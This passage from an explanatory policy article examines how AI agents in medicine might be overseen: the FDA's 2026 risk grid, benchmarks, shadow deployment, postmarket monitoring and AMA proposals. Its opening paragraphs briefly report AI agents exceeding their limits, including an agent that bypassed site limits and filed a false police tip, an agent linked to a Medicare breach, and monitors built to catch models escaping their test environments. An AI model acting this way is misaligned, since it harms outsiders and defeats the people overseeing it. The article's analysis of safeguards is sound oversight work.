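*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic's simplest remedy was to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That restriction would have prevented the false police tip, whatever the agent's instructions. A hospital can also cut off access to live systems while it tests an agent, but not once the agent is at work, because the agent is useless if it cannot reach patient records.

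Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a remedy that suits working agents better. Software watches for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gains internet access. The software blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because it supervises the model live, it doesn't depend on a person reacting in time.

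But it would probably not have stopped the false tip, because the agent was supposed to be on the internet and filling in a public form doesn't look like an escape. A monitor for a hospital would need to recognise actions that are permitted but wrong in context, such as opening the chart of a patient the agent has no reason to treat.

OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The task force may help the government respond faster to another breach, but preventing one depends more on how OpenAI restricts and monitors its agents during training.

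For hospitals, Sean Kelly, an emergency doctor and Imprivata executive, suggests credentials that let an agent do only one task for a set time. The advice is sound, though his company has an interest in it. If the Otter agent's access had expired after one meeting, it could not have joined the next. But such credentials restrict only the agents that use them. If a doctor connects an unapproved agent through her own login, it has all of her access, and the record system may log everything it does as her work.

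## American proposals for matching autonomy to risk

Expiring credentials limit which systems an agent can reach, but someone still has to decide what it may do there without human approval. The central idea of the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is that a company should need stronger evidence the more independently its software acts and the more harm a mistake could do.

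The paper has no legal force. The FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it doesn't propose policy or tell companies what evidence to submit. The agency leaves open whether current law would let it do everything the paper discusses.

Formal rules may be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. In 2020 it began to accept companies' plans for future changes, before Congress had authorised such plans. Clearances such as UpDoc's may therefore show how the FDA views agents before any guidance does. There are few such clearances so far, because most of the 1,000 or more AI devices that the FDA has authorised don't use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive.

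### Two questions about each function

The FDA's grid applies to each function of a product, such as recommending a dose. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels on the first axis: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second axis covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

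Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples. The table arranges them in a simplified grid, with an asterisk beside each placement that is not the FDA's.

| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives non-directive information | General facts about colds* | Score for the risk of heart disease* |
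| Directs an action | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to seek emergency care for chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts under supervision | Renewal of an allergy tablet that a doctor must approve* | Potassium order that a doctor must sign* |
| Acts alone | Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Autonomy alone is a poor measure of risk. The software prescribes without a doctor in both the strep and stroke examples, but the likely harm from a mistake differs. A test has already confirmed the strep infection, and a needless antibiotic usually causes nothing worse than a rash or an upset stomach, though a patient with a severe allergy could die. A clot-dissolving drug can save a patient whose stroke comes from a blocked blood vessel, but if the stroke comes from a bleed, the drug can worsen the bleeding and kill the patient.

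Stroke also shows that the grid doesn't account for the harm caused by delay. Brain tissue dies by the minute during a stroke, so waiting twenty minutes for a doctor's approval could do more harm than the occasional mistake it prevents. The FDA does consider a related problem in software that decides when a patient needs urgent care. It would count it as a failure if the software sent everyone to the emergency department or missed the people who need to go.

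A company can't move its product down the grid by choosing milder words. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. A long conversation may also start with general facts and end with an instruction. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for specialists, because patients are less able to tell when it is wrong.

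Lenz compares the first axis to the probability of harm, since there is less oversight as software approaches full autonomy. But that probability has two parts:

chance of harm = chance of an error × chance that nobody stops it.

Autonomy raises the share of errors that go uncaught, not the number an agent makes. If a supervised agent makes errors in 1% of its actions and the reviewer catches 60% of them, 0.4% of its actions contain uncaught errors. An agent that acts alone but errs in only 0.1% of its actions has a quarter of the supervised agent's rate of uncaught errors. The grid is therefore more useful for deciding how much evidence a company needs than for ranking how dangerous products are.

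Covington notes that the FDA doesn't specify in its paper how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to its three existing risk classes for devices. The paper also gives little guidance on whether a product is a medical device. Hall Render lists care coordination, clinical documentation and patient outreach among the uses of agents that may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. The FDA might therefore not regulate software that enters a wrong allergy in a patient's chart.

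### An exam for a heart-failure agent

The FDA suggests that software with unlimited possible inputs could qualify without being tested on every one, just as doctors qualify without facing every case they will meet in practice. A company would first test the product on benchmarks and then confirm its performance under more realistic conditions. The FDA wants companies to test the finished product, including its tools and instructions, rather than the foundation model alone.

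Suppose a company builds an agent for people with heart failure, whose hearts pump too weakly. These patients usually take several drugs, which doctors start at low doses and raise over weeks or months. One of the drugs, spironolactone, can raise potassium to a dangerous level. The agent reads each patient's weight, blood pressure and laboratory results, changes the doses and orders the next blood test. Because it acts alone and a mistake could stop a patient's heart, it belongs in the riskiest corner of the grid.

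The FDA proposes ten elements for benchmarks. Three concern safety, four concern clinical skill, and two concern whether performance is consistent across different patients and repeated runs. The remaining element applies to agents and covers whether the software can plan within safe limits, recognise tool errors, and stop to involve a person before doing something irreversible.

To test planning, the company could tell the agent to bring every drug to its target dose by a date it can meet only by raising two doses faster than its limits allow. A good agent would report that it will miss the date. To test how the agent handles tool errors, the company could make the record system return a four-month-old potassium result instead of this week's. The agent should notice that the result is old and leave the dose unchanged until it has the right one.

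The requirement to stop before irreversible actions is harder to apply. Strictly speaking, every swallowed dose is irreversible, and if the agent stopped for each one, a doctor would again have to approve every change. A more sensible test is whether someone could correct the effects in time. A small increase in spironolactone would often pass if the patient's blood is checked within a week, but not if the patient can't get to a laboratory. The company would have to settle such definitions before it could mark the exam.

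For agents in general, the FDA asks how autonomy, tool use, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the standard a product must meet. It doesn't propose separate rules for agents.

### From old records to a trial

After the benchmarks, the FDA lists five ways to confirm that the product works in practice, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. It doesn't expect every product to go through a prospective study.

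The simplest test is to run the agent on old records. The company could give it the charts of last year's heart-failure patients and see what doses it would have chosen. This is inexpensive and exposes nobody to risk, but the records show only what happened at the doses doctors chose. If the agent would have doubled a dose that the doctor left unchanged, the next blood test in the chart can't show whether doubling it would have been a mistake.

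In a shadow deployment, the agent makes decisions about current patients, and the hospital records these decisions but hides them from the staff. The hospital can then see every decision the agent would have made, without any of them affecting care. This also tests the agent on the patients and faulty software the hospital has now.

It still can't follow an agent's plan to the end. Suppose the agent makes six dosing decisions for a patient over three months and agrees with the doctor on 90% of decisions, independently each time. The chance that they agree on all six is

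0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

In almost half of the patients, the agent's treatment would differ from the doctor's at some point, and every later result would reflect a dose that the agent hadn't chosen. Shadow deployment is therefore better for testing single decisions than for testing a long course of treatment. It also can't show whether staff would catch the agent's mistakes, because they never see its advice.

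Trained actors can fill some of the gaps by playing patients. An actor might mention dizziness only if the agent asks about it, which would show whether the agent collects the facts it needs before increasing the dose of a drug that lowers blood pressure.

Clinicians can also judge the agent's decisions in real cases, with or without knowing which decisions are the agent's. The FDA mentions two possible standards, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". If ordinary doctors are slow to raise doses of heart-failure drugs, an agent could match the median doctor and still leave many patients undertreated. A panel would set a higher standard, but its members may disagree about difficult cases. The FDA also wants judges to be independent of both the company and the developer of the model, even when the judge is itself a language model.

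The most demanding of the five options is a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial. Only such a study could show whether patients do better when the agent chooses their doses. The other four options seem unlikely to be enough for an agent in the riskiest corner of the grid.

### Less evidence before release

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product in return for more monitoring once it is on sale. The monitoring could include rerunning the benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and checking for drift.

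Innolitics argues strongly for this exchange. A study before release measures one version of the software in one group of patients, months before launch, and the company has to pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring continues as the software and the patients change, and it can find failures nobody thought to test for. Innolitics sells this sort of testing and has campaigned for the idea since 2024, so it has a stake in the outcome, but its point about changing software is still a good one. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association made a similar argument to the FDA before the paper came out, warning that some risks may emerge only after deployment.

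Repeating a benchmark is the most attractive part of the proposal because it can reveal a problem before any patient is harmed. Suppose the heart-failure company runs its agent on the same 1,000 test cases every night, and the agent normally gets about 20 wrong. If a supplier replaces the model without warning and the number of errors jumps to 50, the company will know by morning. A rise to 25 would be much harder to spot, since chance alone could produce anything from about 11 to 29 errors. A fixed test also can't detect a change in the patients, such as more of them having weak kidneys.

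To detect harm to real patients, the company has to wait for it to happen. Suppose that 1% of patients under ordinary care have a dangerous rise in potassium within three months, and that the agent doubles this to 2%. With the usual statistical settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of patients needed in each group is

7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

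Among 2,300 patients, the agent would cause about 23 extra cases. A trial would expose just as many people to the agent, but they would have agreed to take part, an independent board could stop the trial early, and nobody else would be using the agent in the meantime. If the company instead sold it to 20,000 patients in the first three months, there would be about 200 extra cases before the first full set of results came in. If only 200 patients started every three months, it would take almost three years to reach 2,300.

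This arithmetic also supports monitoring after release. If a company tested the agent on 200 patients before release, it would expect about four cases, compared with two in an equal group under ordinary care, a difference far too small to be convincing. Few companies would run a study large enough to detect every rare harm. Monitoring is therefore necessary whatever the FDA requires before release, but it is not a good replacement for evidence that a company could reasonably have collected first.

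Monitoring also needs a comparison group. Heart-failure patients often become ill anyway, and a hospital with 50 of them on the agent would expect, on average, one dangerous potassium rise instead of 0.5. No doctor there could notice the difference. Detecting it would require combining data from many hospitals and comparing them with data from similar patients whose doctors set the doses.

The exchange is most defensible when mistakes are frequent enough to count, quick to show up and easy to correct. It is weakest for rare, severe and irreversible harm, so a regulator should be less willing to accept it as the consequences become more serious. Limiting the number of early users would also reduce the harm. If the company could enrol only 2,300 patients before the first analysis, the agent in the example would cause about 23 extra cases instead of 200.

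### Whether the FDA could enforce the monitoring

Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) explains that the FDA already has some power, under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, to make manufacturers collect and analyse data on products they have sold. The think tank wants regulators to focus postmarket surveillance on AI devices whose outputs give objective cause for concern, as a supplement to testing before release.

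Lenz thinks some of the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. She notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange in earlier guidance but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to make it. That reluctance is understandable, because a company that can't sell its product until it finishes a study has a strong reason to finish it, and much of that pressure disappears after the launch.

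The FDA asks whether software could do some of the monitoring, but acknowledges that someone would have to evaluate that software too. The AI judges in Ghafouri's experiment often missed misreported values. A monitor would need to catch such errors, like the heart-failure agent's recording of a potassium of 5.7 as 4.7.

A supplier's changes are also hard to monitor from outside. The FDA suggests that developers of foundation models could voluntarily give it a confidential file describing a model's design, training data and known failures, along with commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device company could then refer to the file in its application, but it would still have to prove its product was safe. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Hospitals and device companies may have more success requiring notice of updates in their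 contracts.

### The AMA's framework

The comment period on the FDA's paper closed on 19 October 2026. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, has called for oversight of generative AI to be based on risk, protect patients and support responsible innovation. This fits the FDA's grid, though companies and doctors could agree on risk-based oversight and still disagree about where a particular agent belongs in the grid.

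Four days before the deadline, Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reported on the AMA's own framework. Under it, an agent should perform clinical functions only if evidence supports it and it continues to perform well. The framework's four guiding questions cover what the agent may do, in what situations, and who is accountable for its actions.

Attention to the situation is useful for the heart-failure agent. Raising a dose may be reasonable for a stable patient who has had a blood test this week, but unsafe for someone who left hospital yesterday or whose kidneys are failing. A single permission to "adjust heart-failure drugs" would cover all of these patients. A hospital that followed the AMA's approach could instead list the conditions under which the agent must hand the case to a doctor.

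The FDA's paper concerns whether a product is safe enough to sell and covers accountability in less detail. At the end of October the AMA published a second framework, on legal liability. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. It also criticizes indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make one party pay for another's mistakes. A hospital that signed such a clause could have to pay for a fault in the agent that only the developer could have prevented.

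This division is fairer than holding the nearest doctor responsible for everything, which the German doctors and nurses in Mache and colleagues' study feared. But the AMA represents doctors, who benefit if developers and hospitals carry more of the liability, and hospitals, courts or legislators would have to adopt its framework for it to take effect.

### Licensing software like a doctor

Some researchers would go further than the FDA and give clinical AI something like a medical licence. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper cites several such proposals, including a licensure framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in JAMA in 2026. Lenz writes that the FDA drew on medicine's use of training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

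A staged licence for the heart-failure agent might begin with an exam. The agent would then propose doses for a doctor to approve. If its results were good, it could make small dose changes on its own, and later handle more drugs or sicker patients. It would have to requalify at intervals, and the licensing body could withdraw its permission at any stage. Utah's pilot progresses in a similar way but has no pass mark.

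Licensing is attractive mainly because the agent earns its independence gradually, and each stage produces evidence for the next. A 510(k) clearance, by contrast, is mostly a single decision before sale. For an agent that does many tasks, licensing would also work better than a rule that treats it as one device with one fixed use.

The comparison with doctors has weaknesses, however. Examiners can assume that a doctor who knows how to manage potassium levels will place the order she has just written in her notes. On PhysicianBench, the best agents sometimes described the right step but never carried it out. An exam for software would have to test many abilities that examiners take for granted in people.

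Unlike a doctor, a licensed agent could have its model replaced by a supplier twice in six months, and it could repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals. The agent would therefore have to requalify after each important change rather than on a fixed schedule, and the licensing body would need to limit how quickly a new version spreads.

The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician. Its article *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI". In March, AMA members submitted a resolution that cites Doctronic and asks the association to draft model laws that would stop AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care (AMA, 2026).

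Hospitals can consistently reject a licence for an agent while letting it earn authority over particular tasks, since they already let nurses adjust some drugs under a protocol without making them doctors. The practical difference may be small if the agent ends up changing the same doses either way. Doctors have a professional interest in keeping the licence to themselves, but that doesn't make their worries about unsupervised prescribing less reasonable.

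### One agent under three proposals

The proposals would ask different things of the company that makes the heart-failure agent. The licensing column describes the staged licence outlined above.

| | FDA's discussion paper | AMA's frameworks | Licence in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent changes doses alone | Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation in proportion to the risk | Evidence for each clinical function | An exam, then good results under supervision |
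| When a supplier replaces the model | Run the benchmarks again and compare with the original results | Show that performance is still good | Requalify, perhaps under renewed supervision |
| If a patient is harmed | The paper concerns safety, not compensation | Doctors, developers and health systems share liability | Depends on who holds the licence |
| Who could enforce it | The FDA, possibly with new powers | Whoever adopts it | Probably state licensing bodies |

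The FDA's approach gives the company the clearest list of tests but the least guidance on the transition from full supervision to none. A staged licence deals with that transition directly, and the AMA's questions would help a hospital decide which patients to include at each stage. A hospital could combine all three without waiting for a new law by asking the company for its benchmark results, running the agent in shadow mode and then widening its permissions as the evidence improves.

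It could also give the agent different permissions for different actions, since the FDA's grid applies to functions rather than whole products. Ordering an extra potassium test is low risk, so the agent could do it alone from the start. If the result was 5.7, the agent could hold the next dose of spironolactone and alert a doctor, because a short pause is usually safer than more of a drug that raises potassium. A doctor would have to approve any dose increase until the agent had treated enough patients to show that its increases were safe.

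A rule that lets the agent lower doses on its own but requires approval to raise them would not work for every drug. Stopping a beta blocker suddenly, for example, can make the heart race and cause chest pain. The company would have to set permissions for each drug and test the agent on drug combinations, since a change that is safe for a drug taken alone may be dangerous when the patient also takes another.
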